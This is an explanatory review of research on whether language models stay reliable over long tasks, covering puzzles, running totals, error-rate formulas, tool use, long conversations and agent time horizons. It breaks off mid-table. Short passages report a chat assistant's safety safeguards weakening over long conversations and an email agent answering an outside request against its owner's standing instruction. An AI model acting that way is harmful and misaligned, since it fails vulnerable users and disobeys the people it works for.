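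Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found similar collapses on nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They assume that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, and conclude from the abrupt drops that the models rely on brittle heuristics. But on the Tower of Hanoi, a model following the algorithm could also show an abrupt drop, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A constant 0.5% chance of error per move would take accuracy from 86% with five disks to 8% with nine. The position of the first error is better evidence that the failures aren't simple slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant error rate would not depend on the number of disks.

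### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua function that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 almost always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for this puzzle are well known and probably occur in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compare the objection to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands.

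This is a good reason not to count the program as a solution to their test, but the program does help us interpret the failure. A model that can write out the recursive procedure has some representation of the intended algorithm, even if it memorised it, so its failure to list 255 moves can't simply come from not having the algorithm. The failure is closer to one of performance than of competence, which leaves open which part of the execution goes wrong and whether one can fix it without changing the model.

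### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. Their system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a language model for every move. Each call receives the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history, and returns one move and the resulting position. MAKER discards answers with warning signs such as a faulty format, because those answers are more likely to contain a wrong move. It repeats the call for each step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other.

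If the model is right with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

Suppose $p$ is 99%. A lead of three votes then leaves about one wrong move in a million, which gives roughly a one in three chance of solving 20 disks without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. Because one more vote improves the chance of success so much, relatively small models without a long chain of thought were good enough.

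This is strong evidence that language models can carry out the individual steps. It is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, because the researchers decided what counts as a step, and an ordinary program stores the position, passes it on and counts the votes across a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code could solve the whole puzzle, but they use the puzzle as a test bed for long tasks that allow no errors.

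### Steps that voting cannot fix

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, sampling until one answer leads by three votes lowers its accuracy on that step to 23%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checker Jumping. The board has $n$ red checkers on the left, $n$ blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. A checker can slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour, and swapping the two sides takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The prompt contained a winning strategy, so the experiment tested only whether models could carry it out.

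Each step has two parts, choosing a move and writing down the board after it. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini mostly made mistakes in choosing the move, and with up to 12 disks its error rate was at most 8% on any step. This helps explain why voting worked so well for MAKER. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini mostly chose the right move but then wrote the board down wrongly. On its hardest steps, it tended to leave out a checker from a long row of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé point out that transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, much like the small networks that could copy lists only if no item occurred twice. When they tested the two parts separately, with 32 votes each, o4-mini's accuracy on writing down the board was about the same as on the whole step, so most of the failures came from writing down the board.

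Most steps almost never went wrong, but on larger boards a few went wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty depends on the model as well as the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, calls the model again when its answers for a step disagree. It asks for eight consecutive moves from the current position and eight from the previous one, then counts how often each move appears at the disputed step. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

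| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | Isolated steps | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers per colour but nearly always solved the longer one with 16. Success therefore depended more on whether a puzzle contained a step the model was prone to get wrong than on the puzzle's length. On the hardest step with 15 checkers, the model was right half the time when the prompt started at that step and every time when the prompt started two moves earlier. The model could evidently compute the step, but whether it did depended on what came before.

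With LEAD, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens (36,000 per move) to solve a puzzle with 13 checkers, which a short program can solve almost instantly.

### Circuits with and without a code interpreter

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) compares out-of-distribution (OOD) reasoning in models with and without the ability to run code. It uses randomly generated logic circuits, which, unlike the Tower of Hanoi program, a model can't have memorised.

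Each circuit adds up many terms and outputs 1 if the total is odd. A term equals 1 only if its switch is on and three particular bits out of twelve are all 1. The model receives the first $g$ terms and must find the next one from 32 examples, each of which gives the switches, the twelve bits and the circuit's output. The next term's switch is always on, and all later switches are off. Koplow and colleagues call $g$ the depth.

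A smaller version has four bits and two bits per term. Suppose the known terms are "bits 1 and 2" and "bits 2 and 3":

| Bits | Known terms switched on | Their total, odd (1) or even (0) | Circuit's output | Value of the next term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1101 | bits 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1011 | both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | bits 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next term must equal 1 exactly when the output differs from the total of the known terms, as it does in the first two rows. Only bits 1 and 4 are on in both of those rows, so the next term is "bits 1 and 4". A mistake in the third row would make that row look like a third example of the term, and then only bit 4 would be on in all three.

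The method is the same at every depth, but the work grows with depth. At depth 255, about half of the known terms are switched on in each example, so there are roughly 4,000 terms to check across the 32 examples. As in the parity task, one mistake can flip a result.

Koplow and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both at high reasoning effort. A guess would be right one time in 220.

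| Depth | Opus, no code | Sol, no code | Opus, with code | Sol, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 44 of 46 |

(Four more of Sol's attempts at depth 255 ended in server errors.) There are too few trials at depth 15, and none between 15 and 127, to tell where the collapse starts. The contrast at the greater depths is much too large to be chance. Earlier mistakes can't explain it either, because the test scores one term at a time and supplies the correct earlier terms.

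Koplow and colleagues used two smaller Qwen models to test whether writing a program helps by making a model think more carefully, even if nobody runs the program. After a model had used code to solve a step at depth 31, the researchers left its program and the output in the conversation, turned code execution off and asked for the next term. The models were right at most 0.4% of the time, and three chances to revise didn't help. They could not carry out the working program themselves, just as the Apple study's models could not carry out the pseudocode.

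### A memory tool for recurrent networks

A tool can also help by taking over only part of the procedure. *To Infinity and Beyond* studies state space models, a modern type of recurrent network whose fixed-size state limits how many different answers it can give. Once the network has read the question, its answer depends only on the state, and a state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values. Distinguishing all possible 1,000-digit answers takes about 3,300 bits, and longer answers take more, so any fixed-size state is eventually too small. The paper proves that these models can overcome this limit if they are given suitable training examples and can use an external memory an unlimited number of times, but not with a chain of thought or a single use of a tool.

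In the experiments, the tool let the network place pointers in the text, move them left or right by one token and read what was there. The network still had to add the digits and handle the carries. The researchers trained it on step-by-step records of schoolbook addition with numbers of up to five digits. Mamba, a state space model, and an LSTM then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Without the tool, or with only one use of it, the networks had little or no success beyond the training lengths.

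This supports the earlier suspicion that finding the right digits is a large part of what makes long addition hard. However, the tool does not work in every case. Transformers trained in the same way did not generalise to longer sums. On the Tower of Hanoi, the best of ten Mamba networks trained on up to eight disks solved only 49% of puzzles with twelve, and no other type of network generalised beyond eight.

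### What an interpreter changes

These results are a serious objection to the prediction step. Without code, GPT-5.6 Sol found the next term of a deep circuit in at most 3% of cases, but an assistant built on it would still be useful for such problems if it could run code. A deployed model doesn't need to carry out an algorithm itself if it can write the algorithm as a program and run it. The Tower of Hanoi program is as short for twenty disks as for eight, so the model's own work hardly grows with the problem.

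Shojaee and colleagues doubt that a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code or coordinate tools. The circuit experiment counts against this as a general rule, because models that failed almost completely at carrying out the computation almost always managed to program it.

The objection still depends on the model using code when it should. In the circuit experiment, the researchers provided the interpreter and the problem was obviously a computation. In ordinary use, a long calculation may be part of a request to check a contract or plan a delivery route, and the model has to recognise that it is likely to make mistakes without code. Some evidence suggests that models estimate their own token use poorly. When Igbinedion and colleagues asked models how many tokens they had needed for a Tower of Hanoi solution, the estimates were on average 24% too high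 for answers that included complaints about length and 19% too low for the rest. A model that underestimates the work may well list the moves itself instead of writing code, and an illegal move at step 45 would be easy to miss.

The program also has to be correct. Opus still got one circuit in 50 wrong at each of the two greater depths, and the smallest Qwen model often needed several rounds of running and correcting its code. Code has the advantage that a person can read it and the model can test it on a small case with a known answer. A program that passes small tests can still fail on other inputs, as the misplaced carry in the Go language's cryptography code showed, but a person can at least look for the faulty line.

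Many long tasks can't be turned into code. Suppose an assistant has to apply a refund policy to 500 complaint letters. A program can go through the letters and add up the refunds, but the model has to judge each one. MAKER's approach would fit, with a separate call for every letter and a vote on each decision. Voting would correct occasional slips, but not errors on a kind of letter that the model consistently misreads, which is the equivalent of a hard step in Checker Jumping. If the letters refer to one another, the model can't treat each one in isolation, and its ability to keep track of a long series of steps without outside help matters again.

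## Long runs of easy steps

To measure how well a language model keeps track of a long series of steps by itself, researchers use tasks in which every step is easy and only the number of steps grows. The model might add a number to a running total, or increase a counter by one, hundreds of times in a row. The prompt states the procedure, so missing instructions can't explain a mistake. The model may have made an error while following the procedure, or it may have been doing something else. The timing and pattern of its mistakes help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

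### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that errors are independent, and that a single error spoils the result. The probability of getting $n$ steps right is then $p^n$. The horizon length $H_s$ is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$p^{H_s} = s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

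Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the half-success horizon from 69 steps to 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When $p$ is close to 1, the half-success horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that single-step tests understate progress. A gain from 99% to 99.9% looks small on such a test but can make it feasible to complete tasks ten times as long.

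Real models can violate each of these assumptions. A model may notice and correct a mistake, and some steps may be much harder than others. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assigns one error rate to a few key decisions and another to all other tokens. If a 1,000-token text contains ten key decisions with a 1% error rate, and the rate elsewhere is 0.001%, the whole text is correct about 90% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time. The Checker Jumping puzzles fit this pattern, since a few hard steps caused most of the failures.

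The diagnosis step depends most on the assumption of a constant error rate. Someone who applies the right rule and occasionally slips should be no more likely to slip at step 200 than at step 2, provided the steps are equally hard. If the rate rises across equally hard steps, occasional slips cannot fully explain the errors.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and output the new total, with no written reasoning. If the user names *cloud* (31), *table* (−12) and *river* (7) in that order, the correct outputs are 31, 19 and 26.

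All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant error rate, that means an accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. The first turn is slightly easier because the total starts at zero, so no addition is needed. But accuracy also kept falling in later turns. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline isn't just the result of an early mistake carried forward.

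Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. These models can do each operation separately but become unreliable at keeping a value up to date while doing something else.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

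At later turns, the conversation is longer and may contain the model's own wrong answers. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, chose what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

With a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. The more errors the researchers planted in the history, the worse the models did, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted errors still made them worse. This is possibly because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a series of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

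*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes how such an effect could build up. If every expected earlier error adds a fraction $c$ of itself to the current error rate, and the rate after a clean history is $\bar q$, then the error rate at step $t$ is about

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q$ at 0.1% and $c$ at 0.01, the rate is 0.27% at step 100 and 2% at step 300. The formula is only a rough guide, and the paper doesn't fit it to data.

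Self-conditioning can lead to more mistakes after the first, but it can't cause the first, because until then the history contains no mistakes. If a single mistake fails the task, as the horizon formula assumes, self-conditioning doesn't affect the horizon. Qwen3-32B's early failures therefore need another explanation, such as the growing length of the conversation or the difficulty of the combined step.

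The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models when thinking, a form of chain of thought they learned through reinforcement learning, was turned on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary chain of thought did not remove the effect in Gemma3 models. The thinking models drop their reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not refer back to earlier answers in the reasoning that the researchers inspected. Hiding old turns from a model without thinking also helped. Old turns can be hidden in this task because the latest total contains everything the next step needs from them.

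Self-conditioning also occurs outside arithmetic, though it may be weaker than it looks. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. When no action failed, the model succeeded in 40.1% of games, but when failed actions and their error messages took up at least 40% of the text, it succeeded in only 6.7%. Hard games probably produce both more failed actions and fewer successes, so the researchers also paused games at a fixed point and inserted one to three failed actions that left the game unchanged. This lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, but inserting neutral text of the same length also lowered it. The failures themselves accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points, far less than the 33-point gap in the raw comparison.

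### How far the best models of 2025 got

Thinking also lets a model carry out many more steps in one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured how many dictionary words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six. The next table shows the results for four models with thinking, and the error rate that the horizon formula implies for each.

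| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | one in 9,800 steps |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | one in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | one in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | one in 540 |

Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures are a poor guide to how far a current model would get. They still illustrate the formula well, because the first and last models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in implied accuracy per step but by a factor of 18 in the length of task they can handle. The implied rates are only rough equivalents, because a model can add up a list in parts rather than word by word.

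### A counter that fails when the prompt changes

A model's error rate also depends on what else is in the prompt. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger without thinking. Each of 400 messages contains a record with a short code and two numbers. The model must reply with a counter that goes up by one each time, the code in capitals and the sum of the two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead of the sum.

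The model made no counter errors in 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, and a repetition on a second machine gave the same result. If errors are independent, the error rate is unlikely to be above one in 2,700 steps, which implies a half-success horizon (the run length at which half of runs are error-free) of at least 1,800 steps.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes in front of every new message. The block added about 800 tokens to a prompt of about 5,900 and did not stay in the history afterwards. The counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, and on one of them 63% of all lines had the wrong count. The model's accuracy on the codes and sums hardly changed. A block of useful information, listing the codes so far, also broke the counter in every run, usually much sooner. The 8,000 correct steps were therefore good evidence of how reliably the model would count with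 the original kind of prompt, but not with a slightly different one.

In another test, Serval changed a single earlier answer so that its counter was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong value. This differs from self-conditioning because each new count was correct given the one before it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all the runs returned to the right count within two steps. Such reminders also prevented counter errors when the irrelevant block was present, but neutral text of the same length did not. However, an outside program had to supply the true count, so the model wasn't keeping track unaided.

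Duplicate recognition did get worse during a run, with the error rate rising from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase came from the hardest cases, codes that reappeared after 300 steps, which can only occur late in a run. Among codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed no larger a share in the second half than in the first. The rest of the increase came from new codes that the model reported as duplicates, an error that may become more common as the number of codes to remember grows. An error rate can therefore rise with length because later steps are harder, even when all the steps look alike.

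### Computing a hash in 196 calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a longer chain of dependent steps, the standard MD5 procedure. MD5 turns a text into a 32-character code, called a digest, by updating four large numbers over 64 rounds. Tools did all the arithmetic, but the model had to call one for each operation, pass on the right numbers and rearrange them after every round. This required 196 calls, three for each round and four for setting up and finishing. Copying one number wrongly normally changes the entire digest, so a single slip is usually enough to make the final answer wrong.

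On the main hosting service, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. The other 71 of the 105 logged sessions produced no digest, so only 20% of all sessions succeeded. The 20% figure somewhat understates reliability, because the 71 include development runs that the researchers interrupted. But 62% is an overestimate, because it leaves out runs in which the model got stuck in a loop or stopped early, which a user would count as failures. Assuming a constant error rate, 62% corresponds to 99.75% accuracy per call and 20% to 99.2%.

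The unfinished sessions don't fit a constant rate, though, because nearly half of them stopped within the first 24 calls. The results depended heavily on whether the service kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns in its context. When it did not, the model usually failed within 12 to 24 calls, even if the same text appeared in its visible messages. On a second service, the same model produced no correct digest in any of 73 sessions.

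This seems to conflict with the running totals, where dropping old turns helped. The difference may be that the next step in a running total needs only the latest value, so old answers can only interfere. In the MD5 task, the model has to track which round it is in, where the four numbers now belong and which call comes next, and its own notes are a natural place to do this.

### What an average accuracy curve hides

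A curve of accuracy against length can be a very misleading check for a constant error rate. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on written procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step applies one arithmetic operation to two earlier values, as in "$S_5 = S_3 - S_2$". Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95.

That is a large drop, but much smaller than the formula predicts. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps implies 91% per step, which would leave about one correct answer in 7,000 at 95 steps. It would be wrong to conclude that models get better as they go along. The average covers strong and weak models as well as easy and hard operations, and accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Suppose that half the problems have a step accuracy of 99.9% and the other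 half 90%. Average success is then

$$\frac{0.999^n + 0.9^n}{2}$$

which is 79% at 5 steps and 45% at 95. A single rate that matched the first figure would predict 1% for the second. The error rate is constant within every problem, but the average makes it look as if it were falling, because by 95 steps nearly all the hard problems have failed and only easy ones are left.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noted this possibility when applying the constant-rate model to AI agents. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that fitting the usual curves to such data can never rule out an error rate that rises within a task. Zhao therefore compared the same steps at two task lengths. If the error rate per step is constant, a model should do equally well on the first steps whether or not more steps follow. In all four experiments, which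 used two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first ones. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, similar to the way extra text disturbed the ledger counter.

Panda and colleagues also checked the steps that models wrote down. In 5-step procedures, the models that showed their work got 89% of the way through on average before the first error. In 95-step procedures, they got only 28% of the way. Arithmetic mistakes were the most common first error, but the share of first errors caused by using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3%. If both kinds of error occurred at constant rates, their shares should stay the same, although a change in the mix of easy and hard problems could also shift them.

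Outputs without a readable answer, rather than wrong calculations, made up 29% of the failures on 5-step procedures and 43% on 95-step procedures. A score that counts these outputs as errors combines failures to compute a value with failures to report one.

### Accumulating noise and wrong procedures

A rising error rate doesn't fit occasional random slips, but it doesn't prove that the model follows a wrong rule either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that attention always gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. The resulting inaccuracy grows with the length of the task, and the model outputs a wrong token only when the inaccuracy exceeds a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate $r$, and the number of directions in which an error can push the output. With two directions, accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

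$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

Here is how this compares with a constant error rate if both give 50% at 100 steps:

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then drops quickly. Barman and colleagues, among others, treat such a sharp drop as a sign that the model never learned the rule. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, a model that follows a correct procedure can show the same drop because its attention is slightly inaccurate.

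They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, whereas a constant error rate did not. The tasks included a version of the Tower of Hanoi with an explicit rule for every move, where accuracy collapsed as it had in the Apple study. A good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention is the cause, since other mechanisms could give a similar curve. They also tried a remedy based on the attention account, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash first rewrote numbers as polynomials, so that every digit had a label for its place, as it would with index hints. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

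The formula failed completely in one case, ordinary addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy went up and down erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods at different lengths. When they made it use one digit-by-digit method, its accuracy followed the formula. The diagnosis step does apply here, since a model that switches methods with length isn't carrying out a single procedure for addition. The irregular pattern suggests such switching, because neither random slips nor accumulating noise would produce it.

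The MD5 runs contain an even clearer pattern. In seven long runs, the model jumped from round 39 to round 48. MD5 has four blocks of 16 rounds, and rounds 40 to 47 are the second half of the third block. A couple of runs also skipped the second half of the second block. No successful run contained such a jump. Random errors would not keep removing the same eight rounds, so in these runs the model was following a shortened version of the procedure, even though the prompt contained the full one.

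Self-conditioning is harder to classify. The correct new total depends only on the previous total and the new number, and whether the answer at turn 40 was right has no bearing on turn 100. A model whose accuracy depends on earlier errors is not strictly carrying out the intended algorithm, which ignores them. But the same large models add almost perfectly after an error-free history, so the diagnosis step is correct about them only in this strict sense, and it would be misleading to say that they haven't learned to keep a running total.

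Self-conditioning concentrates errors in runs that have already gone wrong, whereas independent errors would be spread evenly across all runs. If one run in 50 goes badly and half of its later answers are wrong, the overall error rate is only about 1%. Someone who checks a few randomly chosen answers may therefore find no errors and miss the bad run.

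## Long conversations and long tasks in deployed systems

A conversation with an assistant can also be a long run of mostly easy steps, and a safety rule is supposed to hold at every step. In its August 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first expresses suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

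This looks like a failure on longer inputs in a product that millions of people use. It is hard to classify as a failure of length generalisation, though, because OpenAI didn't say how long its training conversations were. Long conversations also differ from short ones in other ways. The topic may have drifted, the user may be more distressed, and the text contains many of the model's own replies. The statement is good evidence that the problem occurred, but it gave no failure rates and didn't compare the same message early and late in a conversation, so it is weak evidence that length caused the problem.

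Deployed products also include safeguards outside the model. OpenAI uses separate classifiers to block responses that break its rules, so a lapse by the model may not reach the user. The company acknowledged that these classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they rated its severity too low.

### Warning signs in earlier messages

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) is about messages that seem harmless alone but not in light of what the user wrote earlier. In tests on long single conversations, safe responses increased by up to 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. To alert the model to warning signs from earlier conversations, OpenAI gives it short safety summaries. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI reports improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm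 and 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

These gains are relative, so they don't show how many unsafe responses remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The tests also address a slightly different problem from the one in the 2025 statement. They concern models that overlook earlier warning signs, but a model whose safeguards weaken may recognise the danger and still respond badly. The summaries are a plausible remedy for both problems, much as reminders of the true count kept Serval's ledger on track.

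### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of multiple turns from the effect of longer input. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database or solving a word problem, and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once.

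When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction, so neither the rewording nor the amount of information explains the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer even when later pieces contradicted it. Performance dropped even when an instruction was split over only two turns, which suggests that some apparent failures on long conversations are failures to revise an early guess.

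Laban and colleagues also repeated each conversation several times. A model's best runs got only moderately worse in conversation, but the gap between its best and worst runs roughly doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but much less reliably.

What the user writes can also affect reliability in long conversations. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes a study of seven models in which an answer that looked reliable in one exchange could become unstable after the user repeated a false claim. The repetition both lengthens the conversation and puts pressure on the model. Separating these effects would require a comparison with an equally long conversation in which the user repeats nothing false.

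### Where agents lose the thread

Agents are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking on a web page or running a command, and reading the results. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) present HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens such tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

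Agents' success fell slowly at first and then sharply as the number of subtasks grew. The sharp drop came almost immediately in tasks on websites and with simulated robots, and later in tasks on databases and operating systems. The number of subtasks at which success drops sharply is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of work. Some of this difference may arise because errors add up faster when each subtask is harder. Each added subtask can also require several new actions, so the work may grow faster than the number of subtasks.

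Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven types. Errors in planning and in memory became more prominent as tasks grew. The model's labels agreed with one expert's at 0.84, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Each comparison used 40 failed runs. The types are thus fairly consistent, but the boundaries between them are a matter of judgement.

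Two of the memory failures look alike from outside but have different remedies. In one, the surrounding software has cut off the instruction or summarised it away, so it is no longer in the text the model receives. In the other, the instruction is still there but the model doesn't follow it. The researchers describe an email agent whose owner told it, at the start of a session, never to respond to outside requests. After hundreds of turns of routine internal mail, it answered a polite outside request, although the instruction was still in its context. This closely resembles OpenAI's example. But it is a single incident, and without a test of the same request on the first turn, we can't tell whether the agent would have obeyed the instruction then.

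In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) recommend distinguishing between how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system stores information between steps or sessions. A task of a thousand steps may fit into a short context if the software around the model stores the information needed for later steps. They add that better software often lets the same model complete longer tasks. A failure on a long task is therefore evidence about the whole system, and only sometimes about what the model has learned.

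Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Two models from 2025 are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and later results on software tasks suggest otherwise.

### Software tasks that take people hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates agents' time horizons on software tasks, again measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

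This progress counts against a simple version of the prediction step. It was much greater than someone would have expected if they had concluded from the Tower of Hanoi results of June 2025 that reasoning models would stay unreliable on all long tasks. One likely reason is that software agents can run their code, read the error messages and try again, so a mistake at step 45 need not spoil the result.

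Time horizons combine the difficulty of a task with its length, and a model can improve on either, so they don't measure length generalisation itself. A task that takes a person 20 hours usually contains harder problems than one that takes 20 minutes, and the agent may need few or many steps to complete it.

The exact figures are also less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set of tasks contained few hard enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3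 in either direction. Such an error could put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

### What a 50% horizon says about 99%

A 50% success rate is acceptable if someone checks the result and little is lost when an attempt fails. Running a payroll needs a much higher rate, so the useful figure there is the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. Calculating that length from the length it completes 50% of the time requires knowing how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

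METR fits a curve of this form, where $t$ is the time a person needs, $H$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets the steepness:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

A small $\beta$ means that success rises only slowly as tasks get shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a $\beta$ of about 0.81. With the constant error rate described in the previous section, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes.

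The table applies both curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours. Only the first row is a measurement. The second curve assumes that the new result has the same steepness as GPT-5's.

| Chance of success | Constant error rate | Curve with GPT-5's steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
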